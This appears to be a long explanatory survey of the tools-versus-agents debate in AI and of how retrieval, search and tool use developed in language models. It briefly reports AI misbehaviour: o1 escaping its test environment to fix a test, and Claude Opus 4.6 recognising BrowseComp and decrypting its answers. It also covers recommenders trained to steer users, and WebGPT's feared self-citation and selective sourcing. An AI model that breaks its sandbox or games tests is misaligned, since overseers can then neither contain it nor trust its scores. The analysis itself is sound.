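Karnofsky argued that a tool has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so it makes no sense to describe it as wanting something. This argument works well for Google Maps, whose search only ranks routes, but less well for software that can obtain data or computing power during its search. GPT-3 was not quite like either. It did not score possible actions and could not obtain anything, but Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

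An AI's answers can also change the world even if it has no hidden goals, because people act on them. Gwern points out that Google Maps is useful only if people drive its routes, and that traffic changes when enough of them do. When every driver takes the road that looks fastest, they can all end up slower, though none of them chose that result. Opening an extra road can even make every journey longer, an effect called Braess's paradox.

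A company can train a system to exploit this kind of influence. YouTube's recommendation system is an adviser by Karnofsky's definition, since it only suggests videos and viewers choose what to watch. Its engineers replaced a version that predicted the next video with one that also accounted for the later effects of its suggestions. The lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new version still only made suggestions, but its training rewarded it for changing what viewers did later.

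Bostrom worried that people could misuse even an oracle that works perfectly. Its answers could give its owner enormous power, so it matters which people make the decisions. He considered building an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. That might well be wise, but it gives part of the decision back to the machine.

### Can people check the advice?

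Anyone with a computer can check an oracle's factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but its plans for changing the world are harder to check. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. No one would approve the first, but people might approve a plan with a subtler flaw, because they can only read a summary of it. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary may leave out an important drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

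This can go wrong even without deception. Grace considers an AI that honestly tries to describe what its plan would do. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the AI has to pick out the details that people might object to, which requires already having a fairly good idea of what they value. If it is wrong about their values and has no sign of the error, a preview of the plan will not help much.

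InstructGPT's training relied on people checking answers, but the contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. Gwern reports that raters readily accept fluent mistakes, especially on subjects they don't know or when checking would take a lot of research. If raters miss an error, the reward model can learn to score it highly. Experts don't always check either. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the decisions in a legal database before they filed the brief, but they didn't.

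People do sometimes catch a dangerous mistake, though. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but staff compared separate warning systems and found the error. Those computers also only provided advice, and people caught the mistake because they had a second source of information, time to consult it and a strong reason to do so. Someone approving their fiftieth AI-drafted email of the day may have none of these.

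### Would people choose a system that only advises?

Gwern's main argument is that agents will displace tools because they are better, and part of that argument is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed of trading. More generally, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the pressure to remove that person grows.

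People may also stop adding anything useful to the AI's work. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors were increasingly deciding games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

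These examples are consistent with keeping people involved to some degree. Grace notes that a daily check on a system that does an immense number of tasks might slow it very little, whereas approving every internal decision would be hopelessly slow. Removing people can also be expensive. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for machines because the rules never change and everyone agrees on who won, whereas an assistant writing to a client has no such clear measure of success.

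Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it can do as well as a tool where acting is useless and better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

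Much of the argument from intelligence concerns actions that never leave the computer, such as choosing training examples or deciding how long to work on a problem. A developer could allow all of these and still build a product that only displays its answers. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, for example, a person placed the program's stones on the board. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that developers will train AI through trial and error, but weaker reason to think they have to give the finished system an email account. The economic argument supports that step more directly.

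*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being used as an agent. If someone asks an AI for the most effective plan that uses the resources they have, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work.

Karnofsky had anticipated that some developers might build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore theories about how to give AI good goals, so the sensible response was security measures to stop them. But Gwern's argument assumes only that ordinary customers would rather have a finished job than good advice, so it applies even if developers aren't reckless. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead expected narrow systems to win out economically. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals and proposed thinking of it as a collection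 of services.

So far, Gwern's economic prediction looks more accurate than Karnofsky's default picture of AI as a tool. Companies sell agents that send email and edit code, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that users want them. But Oh and colleagues found that most deployed products were still reactive in September 2026. Companies have been quicker to let AI act than to let it decide when to start, which is consistent with Gwern's argument because it allows for agents that wait for orders.

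The same page makes the stronger claim that developers cannot simply choose to build docile tools, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 already had a task and a computer to work on, so this is not evidence that a model confined to text would do anything similar.

Karnofsky himself became much more worried about AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled assuming that experts had good reasons for not being worried, and that one of these was probably the difference between tools and agents. Getting to know AI researchers better helped change his mind.

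### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues revived the case for AI without agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and use them to estimate how likely various answers are and how uncertain it should be. It would not pursue goals in the world. They propose using it to speed up science, screen the actions of AI agents for danger, and help build more intelligent AI safely. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

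The proposal addresses the objection that answers influence the world. It would fix the training objective so that it does not depend on interactions with the real world. Unlike YouTube's recommender, the system would then not be rewarded for steering people. The proposal also suggests restricting the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under conditions that may not hold, such as how heavy the traffic would be if nobody saw the forecast. People's belief in such a forecast cannot make it true, so the system has no reason to pick an answer for its influence. The restriction makes the forecast less useful, because it may be badly wrong about the traffic once thousands of drivers have read it.

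A harder problem, which Bostrom had already identified, is that each of his types of AI can more or less imitate the others. Someone could ask a Scientist AI what a skilled agent would do next, have a program carry out the answer and report the result, and then ask again. The whole arrangement would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI only answered questions. The designers can train the model not to pursue goals, but they cannot stop other people from building a program like this around it unless they also control who has access to the model.

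Using a Scientist AI to screen an agent's actions looks more likely to survive competition, because it doesn't require everyone to give up agents. But the screening must be fast enough that companies will tolerate the delay, and accurate enough to recognise harm that the agent's developers missed.

### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, would allow much more than Karnofsky's tools. They sort programs into five levels by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls, and object only to building the highest.

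| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output, which the program prints |
| Router | Which of several ready-made paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run and what inputs to give it |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They argue that risk grows as people give up control. A mistake by a simple processor produces a wrong sentence. A system at the tool-call level can run the wrong function, and in a multi-step agent one error can lead to several more. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it. At the first four levels, developers determine which code the system can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might open a route no one thought to block.

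Keeping AI at the lowest level would still leave some dangers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a simple processor can produce falsehoods and can seem human enough for people to rely on it too much. People come to trust a system that is usually right, so they are more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

The five levels measure autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues list separately from proactivity. Their sample code for a fully autonomous agent begins with a user's request, so a system can reach the top level and still be reactive.

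Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error, and that general-purpose AI, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AI that capable, and they see no clear benefit in giving up all control. But they also say that AI becomes more helpful at each level of autonomy, so their conclusion depends on the last level adding more risk than help. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They sorted the benefits and risks described in research papers and news reports and by companies, and did not compare how often systems at different levels cause harm.

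The proposal is also unclear about which systems it would forbid. The paper's table classes any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, but elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A programming assistant that writes a small test and runs it on a sealed-off computer meets the first definition but not the second. The first definition would forbid many ordinary coding tools. The second would allow them as long as the computer stayed sealed off, and the argument would then be about how to make sure it did.

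## From a fixed lookup to models that decide when to search, 2020–2026

Well before ChatGPT, researchers worked on letting language models look up facts they had not learned in training. In early systems, software ran one search per question and passed the results to the model. Later models chose their own searches, and by 2025 companies were selling agents that could research a single question for many minutes.

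### One lookup per question

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the early method its usual name, often shortened to RAG. The paper's system answered questions using Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a small language model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about.
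2. When a question arrives, a second small model turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Training has shaped the vectors so that this score is high when the passage is likely to help. The software fetches the passages with the highest scores, five or ten of them during training.
4. A larger model, the generator, reads the question together with each passage and works out how probable each possible answer is.

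The passages may point to different answers, so the system has to combine them. If *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a passage, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the fetched passages. The first factor, *p*(*z* | *x*), is the passage's weight. It is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the passage's score, so if there are only two passages and one scores 0.85 higher, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The second factor is the probability that the generator gives the answer after reading that passage.

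Suppose someone in late 2018 asks who the president of Peru is. The software fetches a biography of Martín Vizcarra, with a weight of 0.7, and a history of the presidency, with a weight of 0.3. The generator gives "Martín Vizcarra" a probability of 0.9 after reading the biography but only 0.2 after reading the history. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. (These numbers are illustrative.)

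The same sum lets the system learn which passages help, without anyone labelling the right one. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, a Google system from a few months earlier, worked out how training on a correct answer changes each passage's score. The push on the score is

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

In the Peru example, the push is (0.9 / 0.69 − 1) × 0.7, or +0.21, for the biography and −0.21 for the history. The push is positive if a passage made the right answer more likely than the passages did on average. Lewis and colleagues did benefit from labelled passages, because their retriever came from earlier work that had used them.

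One version of RAG assumes that the whole answer comes from a single passage, while another can switch passages from word to word. The difference matters when parts of an answer come from different passages. Suppose two passages have equal weight. The first gives one part of the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other part 0.1, and the second gives the reverse. The single-passage version gives the full answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The switching version averages the passages for each part separately, which gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. When Lewis and colleagues used the system to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the switching version drew on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*.

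On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, RAG got 44.5% exactly right. T5, a model without retrieval, got 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion weights and RAG's generator had only 400 million. The comparison showed that looking things up could make up for a much smaller model.

It also made knowledge easy to update. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, without any retraining in between.

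*REALM* and RETRO built retrieval more deeply into training. *REALM* learned to search while it was still learning language, by finding passages that helped it fill in names and dates hidden from sentences. It beat earlier systems by 4 to 16 percentage points on three sets of questions. RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), looked for similar text after every 64 tokens, or roughly 45 words. With a database of about 2 trillion tokens, it predicted a varied collection of texts about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many weights. Part of that gain came from copying passages that overlapped with the test, but Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO also drew more general knowledge from what it retrieved. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes such systems as a way to move knowledge out of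 a model's weights and into an outside store.

RETRO searched on a fixed schedule, once every 64 tokens, whether or not the next tokens needed it. *REALM* added an empty passage to the retrieved ones so that the model could learn to favor it when a lookup was unnecessary, but the software still ran the search.

### Choosing what to look up

One lookup isn't enough for a question like "Why did the founder of Versus die?", which comes from a test of multi-step questions. The system has to find out who founded Versus before it can look up why that person died.

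OpenAI's WebGPT could do this because it chose each step itself. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and a short list of commands for searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, finding a phrase on a page, going back, quoting a passage and stopping. At each step the model received the question, the text on the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, then issued one command. It could take up to 100 actions in the main tests. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

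GPT-3 did not know these commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The best version of WebGPT researched each question 64 times and submitted the answer that the reward model scored highest.

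People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the forum's top-voted ones 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative. As Nakano and colleagues point out, many of the forum's questions attract only a few low-effort replies, whereas the demonstrators had the same tools and much the same instructions as the model. But that comparison was still uneven, because the model got 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrators did not.

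### Choosing when to look

Searching more often is not always better. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, compared ChatGPT's accuracy with and without retrieved passages:

| Type of question | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known people and things | 29.3% | 50.8% |
| General trivia | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Whether a health claim is true | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Science exam questions | 75.3% | 75.3% |

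Retrieval greatly improved ChatGPT's answers about obscure subjects, where the model had little stored knowledge. It made answers about trivia and health claims much worse, probably because irrelevant passages interfered with what the model could already recall or work out.

One remedy is to search only when the model seems unsure. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced a method called FLARE that does this. The model drafts its next sentence, and the software checks the probability the model gave to each token. If every probability is above a threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise, the software searches for the sentence's topic and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

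The draft can mislead the search if it contains a mistake. In one example, the model drafts a sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence might bring up pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either leaves out the uncertain words or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

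GPT-3.5 answered 28.2% of the multi-step questions correctly without retrieval, 39.4% with one lookup and 51.0% with FLARE. On a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly need common sense, such as whether a pear would sink in water, one lookup reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When Jiang and colleagues set FLARE to search more often on these questions, accuracy began to fall once more than half of the sentences triggered a search. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other sets, one of short conversational replies and one of the Reddit questions that WebGPT had answered.

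The method depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that large models tend to be unsure in such cases, but a model that is confident about an outdated fact will state it without searching. As a result, people who most need a lookup, such as someone asking about a law that changed last month, may not get one.

Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to search, instead of leaving that decision to a rule in the software. Before each sentence, the model predicts whether a lookup would help. If so, it fetches several passages and writes a candidate sentence from each one. It then grades each candidate on whether the passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence, and how useful the answer is. The model adds the candidate with the best combined score to the answer.

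Asai and colleagues taught the model this by having GPT-4 make thousands of such judgements, training a smaller model to imitate them, and using the smaller model to mark up about 150,000 training examples. The finished system, with 13 billion weights, correctly answered 55.8% of the questions about little-known subjects, compared with 50.8% for ChatGPT with retrieval.

For most tasks, Asai and colleagues had Self-RAG search whenever it gave "yes, look this up" a probability above 0.2. Horvitz derived the same kind of threshold for LookOut. By his formula, *C* / (*B* + *C*), a threshold of 0.2 makes sense if a useful search does four times as much good as a needless one does harm. That threshold may be about right for obscure facts, but it looks too low for a question about a pear. Asai and colleagues simply picked it to encourage frequent searching.

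### Learning from whether the answer was right

Training WebGPT took thousands of human demonstrations, and training Self-RAG took GPT-4's judgements. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) needed only questions with known answers. They told the model it could search any number of times, and it learned during training when searching helped.

The model reasons in text until it decides to search, then writes a query between two markers. The software pauses the model, runs the query and adds the results to the context window. The model then continues and may search again. It stops when it gives a final answer or reaches its step limit. During training, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one.

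In one version, the model attempts each question several times and training compares the attempts. If two out of five are right, the average reward is 0.4, so the right ones score 0.6 above average and the wrong ones 0.4 below. Training then makes the choices in the right attempts more likely, including their search queries. If all five fail, they earn the same reward, so the model has no difference to learn from. The search results don't count towards the update, because the model did not write them and shouldn't learn to produce them.

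This training improved the average score across seven sets of questions by 41% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 20% for one with 3 billion, compared with retrieval methods without such training. These are relative gains, so a 41% improvement would take a model from 30% correct to about 42%.

InstructGPT's training rewarded a single reply. *Search-R1* also gives one reward at the end, but the model may have searched several times by then, so it can learn that an early query was useful because of what it led to. However, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model found it on a reliable page, guessed it, or remembered it and ran one pointless search. The reward doesn't encourage the model to prefer good sources or to cite them accurately.

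### Deep research

From 2025, companies sold long searches of this kind as "deep research". OpenAI's product of that name takes a question, searches and reads for many minutes, and returns a report with citations. A user might ask it to compare the rules on late payment in France and Germany, and do something else while it runs.

On the four questions used to distinguish the invoice systems, these products have much more information and far greater persistence than a chat model with one lookup, but the user still starts the work. A deep research agent may run dozens of searches that nobody individually requested, all to answer the question it was given. It won't look into late payment unless the translator asks about it.

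Nakano and colleagues restricted WebGPT to sending queries and following existing links, partly because they saw a risk in letting it fill in forms. They wrote that it could then edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training might reward it for doing so. They thought the risk was very low with WebGPT, but argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web.

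Deciding to search resembles one part of proactive work, because the system has to detect that something is missing. But FLARE only has to detect a gap in a sentence it is writing, and *Search-R1* can check its final answer against an answer key. An assistant deciding whether to mention an unsent invoice has to detect a gap in someone else's affairs, and there is rarely an answer key for that.

### Scores on BrowseComp

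The best-known test of long searches is BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. People wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers, and confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of deep research could not solve them. The full test is so expensive to run that the same paper introduced a 120-question version for university laboratories.

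Scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported 51.5% for deep research and 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. Models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher still, but by then the scores had become hard to interpret.

One problem is that a model with a search engine can come across the test answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose both questions and answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers, which isn't the kind of research the test was meant to measure.

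The other problem is that models can answer some of the questions from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu gave eleven models the BrowseComp questions without any search tools. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, still got 44.5% right, not far below deep research's score with access to the web. The models may have learned the underlying facts during training or seen the leaked answers. Either way, a high score no longer shows that a model found the answers by searching.

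The researchers built a replacement, LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They took these facts from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogues, and avoided prominent events. Models did much worse once they could not rely on memory. The test will need new questions regularly because the next models' training data will include today's recent facts.

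### Bad pages and bad citations

A model that searches well can still give wrong answers if its source is wrong or outdated. The experiment with world leaders showed this as well as how easily RAG's knowledge could be updated. When Lewis and colleagues asked for the 2018 leaders but left the 2016 Wikipedia in place, RAG got only 4% right. An assistant that finds an old page about tax rates has the same problem, unless it checks the date and looks for something newer.

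Other pages had been false from the start. When asked, in a test built around common misconceptions, whether a wish made in a dream would come true, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought" and cited a source. It also tended to accept whatever a question assumed. It was still more truthful than GPT-3 on this test, with 75% of its answers true, but only 54% were both true and informative. None of these pages were written to attack a language model, as some pages now are.

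Citations ought to help, because a reader can check a claim against its source much more easily than from scratch. But the source has to support the claim. Asai and colleagues measured this on questions that call for longer answers:

| System (2023) | Citation precision |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 with retrieval, 13 billion weights | 2.3% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 65.1% |
| Self-RAG, 13 billion weights | 70.3% |

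Citation precision measures how often the cited passages fully support what the model wrote. Even the best of these systems fell well short of full precision. Asai and colleagues could raise Self-RAG's precision by giving more weight to its own grade of how well the passages supported its answer, but the writing became less fluent, since longer and smoother answers tend to include claims that no source supports. Today's models are much more capable, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The trade-off could well persist, because readers like fluent answers and rarely open the sources.

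A citation can also be accurate and still mislead. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training encouraged WebGPT to pick references that raters would find convincing, even when these did not fairly represent the evidence. A rater who sees only pages that support a claim cannot tell whether the model left out evidence against it. The researchers also worried that citations would make people trust the answers too much. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

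### Searching to confirm, and failing to ask

The Harbin and Xiaohongshu study suggests that models still choose their evidence this way. More than half of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning rather than anything they had found, and the share rose to 70–80% as a search went on. When a useful page turned up, the four agents examined used it less than a third of the time. They seemed to settle on an answer early and then look for pages that agreed with it.

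In another experiment, the researchers left the search engine running but removed every page that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without any search to 8.0% with the altered search engine, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The Decoder presents this as evidence that searching can pull agents away from correct hunches. That's true, but it isn't obviously a fault, since a careful person who remembered an answer, searched at length and found no support for it would probably start to doubt it too. The agents' low use of relevant pages is more worrying, because in those cases the evidence was there.

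Sometimes the missing information isn't on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test from Tencent and Tsinghua University with 211 research tasks that are ambiguous or partly wrong. For example, a description might fit two people, or a question might leave out the year. At each stage the agent can search again, ask the user or give an answer. A second model plays the user and supplies a clue if the agent asks a useful question.

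Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best of eleven models from 2026, getting 43.1% of the tasks right without a warning that the requests might be ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.8%, and the weakest model got 12.3%. The agents' main weakness was that they didn't ask for clarification. Many kept searching instead, which was often worse than guessing, because once an agent had picked the wrong person, each further search found more information about that person.

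Newer models may well ask more often. A test in which the simulated user always has a helpful clue ready also probably overstates how much asking helps with a busy human. Still, there are some questions only the user can settle. If the translator asks for the contract for the March job, and two clients had jobs in March, reading both contracts won't reveal which one the translator meant.

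## How language models came to use tools, 2021–2026

The method that lets a model use a search engine also lets it use other tools to check a calendar, do sums, buy groceries or operate a computer. Researchers and companies worked out most of this method between 2021 and 2025.

### One tool call in full

Anthropic's *Tutorial* shows programmers how to build an agent that manages a calendar. In one example, the user asks the agent to check the calendar for Monday 30 March 2026 and then schedule a one-hour planning session that day, avoiding any conflicts.

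1. The harness sends the model this request along with descriptions of two tools. One lists the events on a date, and the other creates an event. Each description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. A new event must have a title, a start and an end, while the list of guests is optional.
2. The model writes a call containing the name `list_calendar_events` and the input `{"date": "2026-03-30"}`. Then it stops.
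3. The harness runs the function and gets back one meeting, from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model now has the meeting in its context window. It writes a second call, which creates a planning session from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., and the harness runs that too.
6. The model tells the user about the existing meeting and the new session. This reply contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

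The harness does this with a short loop of code. As long as the model's latest reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop turns a language model into an agent, and the programmer doesn't have to know in advance how many calls a job will take.

The loop also lets the model respond to failures. In another of the tutorial's examples, the user wants a meeting with 15 people, but the calendar allows only ten. The harness returns the error message in place of a result, and the model offers to split the meeting in two or let the user pick ten people.

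According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It sees only a tool's description and result, not the code behind it. The tutorial's calendar functions return a fixed reply and never create an event. The model still tells the user that it has scheduled the session, because the harness returned text saying so.

Only the harness can therefore act, and it can block a call, change it or ask a person first. If a developer leaves out the email function, nothing the model writes will send an email, provided the other tools can't send one either. That is harder to ensure with broad tools. Anthropic publishes a standard description of a tool for running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. This tool might be able to send email, delete files and install programs, so the harness has to inspect each command or restrict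 the computer it runs on.

The developer doesn't always control the whole harness. Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search, and may complete several calls before the developer's program receives anything.

### Handing sums to a calculator

In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT learned to use a browser from thousands of human demonstrations. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design that could include many tools. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. A neural network called a router sends each input to the most suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. Inputs that suit no module go to a general-purpose language model.

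A system that uses a calculator must first work out which calculation to do. "I lost one ball" and "One ball was taken from me" both call for subtracting one, though neither mentions subtraction. Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs trained a model with 7 billion weights to extract the numbers and the operation from a question. Although the model was trained only on problems with one-digit numbers, the system got every addition and at least 98% of multiplications right on problems with up to nine digits. GPT-3 had managed only about a tenth of five-digit additions.

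All of the remaining errors came from giving the calculator the wrong input, and these errors could become common when the questions changed. After training only on numerals, the system got 15.6% of problems right when the numbers were spelled out, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen". Training on spelled-out numbers carried over to numerals almost perfectly. A system trained on addition alone got 97% of multiplications right but 48% of divisions. Every tool carries the same risk. A calendar, for example, will accept a meeting on the wrong Monday.

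### Reasoning between actions

A job with several steps also requires the model to keep track of what it has done and what comes next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model write notes, which they called thoughts, in between its actions. If *A* is the set of available actions and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text, the model chooses its next step from

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

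An action, such as a search, returns an observation. A thought returns no observation and changes only the context window, where it remains for the model to use later. The model might use one thought to break the goal into parts, and another to note that the last search failed and suggest a different one.

For their main tests, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, a few examples in which people had written out the thoughts, actions and observations for similar tasks. They didn't train the model further for these tests.

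One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 places to look and take more than 50 steps. With the best set of examples, PaLM completed 71% of 134 new games, compared with at most 45% when the researchers deleted the thoughts from the examples. In one game played without thoughts, the model kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

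Another test, WebShop, simulated an online shop with 1.18 million real products. The model had to buy a product that matched a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. It met every requirement 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without them, compared with 60% for human experts.

The method did less well on multi-step factual questions. PaLM got 27.4% right when it could search Wikipedia between thoughts, and 29.4% when it reasoned entirely from memory. Yao and colleagues examined samples of the failures to find out why:

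| Cause of failure | With searching | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Useless search results | 23% | Not applicable |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the answer key | 29% | 28% |

Searching stopped the model from making things up, but the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Combining search with answering from memory worked best. When the model had found no answer after seven steps, the software had it answer from memory 21 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 35.1%.

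*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the new task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. Yao and colleagues' results partly support this. Their examples came from the same type of task as each test game, and the success rate ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which examples they used. But similarity can't easily explain the whole gap between ReAct's 71% and the 45% achieved without thoughts, because both versions used the same examples. The critique gives good reason to doubt that ReAct gave PaLM a general ability to plan. It matters less for later agents, whose developers train them to use tools.

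### Toolformer's filter

MRKL's router needed specially made training problems for its calculator, and ReAct needed hand-written examples for each kind of task. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), working mainly at Meta, wanted a model to learn from ordinary text when a tool would help. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

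1. The researchers showed GPT-J a few examples of calls to a tool, then had it insert possible calls into a large collection of web pages.
2. Their software ran all of these calls.
3. A filter kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict.
4. The researchers trained GPT-J on the pages with the surviving calls left in.

The filter uses the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. A lower loss means a better prediction. Schick and colleagues averaged it over the next five tokens, and the weights fell steadily so that the first counted five times as much as the fifth. If *L*<sup>+</sup> is the loss when the model has the call and its result, and *L*<sup>−</sup> is the loss without the result, the filter keeps the call when

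$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

where *τ* is a threshold, normally 1.0. Suppose the loss falls from 2.1 to 0.9. The fall is 1.2, so the call stays in the training data. In terms of probability, the model's average for each token (a weighted geometric mean) has gone from *e*<sup>−2.1</sup>, or 12%, to *e*<sup>−0.9</sup>, or 41%. A threshold of 1.0 requires this average to rise by a factor of at least *e*, or about 2.7.

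The filter also has to account for hints in the call itself. Asking who publishes a certain medical journal makes the name of a medical society more likely to come next, even without an answer. *L*<sup>−</sup> is therefore the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. If the unanswered call had already reduced the loss from 2.1 to 1.6 in the example, the result would reduce it by only another 0.7, and the filter would remove the call.

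In a web page's notice that something would be open on "Friday, March 10", GPT-J inserted a calendar call after "Friday". The result, Thursday 9 March 2017, cut the loss by 2.11. A call in the middle of "Enjoy these pictures from the Easter Egg Hunt" cut the loss by only 0.33, so the filter removed the call. Another call, in the middle of a sentence about a fire drill at Disneyland, raised the loss by 0.41.

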